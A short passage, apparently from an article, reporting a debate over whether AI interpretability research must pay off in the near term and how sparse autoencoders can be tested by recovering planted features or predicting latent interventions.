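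A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the demand that research be useful in the near term. The commenter argued that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that nobody can say in advance how they will help. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. On this view, insisting on benefits within ten years would steer people away from such work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI even if they never solve the whole problem.

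Examples like Newton leave out the many curious people whose ideas led nowhere, so they can't show how often open-ended research succeeds. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also accept curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers regularly test their insights on something objective. For SAEs, that test could be recovering features that researchers have planted, or predicting what happens when a latent changes. Success at either would count as scientific progress even without an immediate use in a product or safety audit, but SAEs have had trouble with both.
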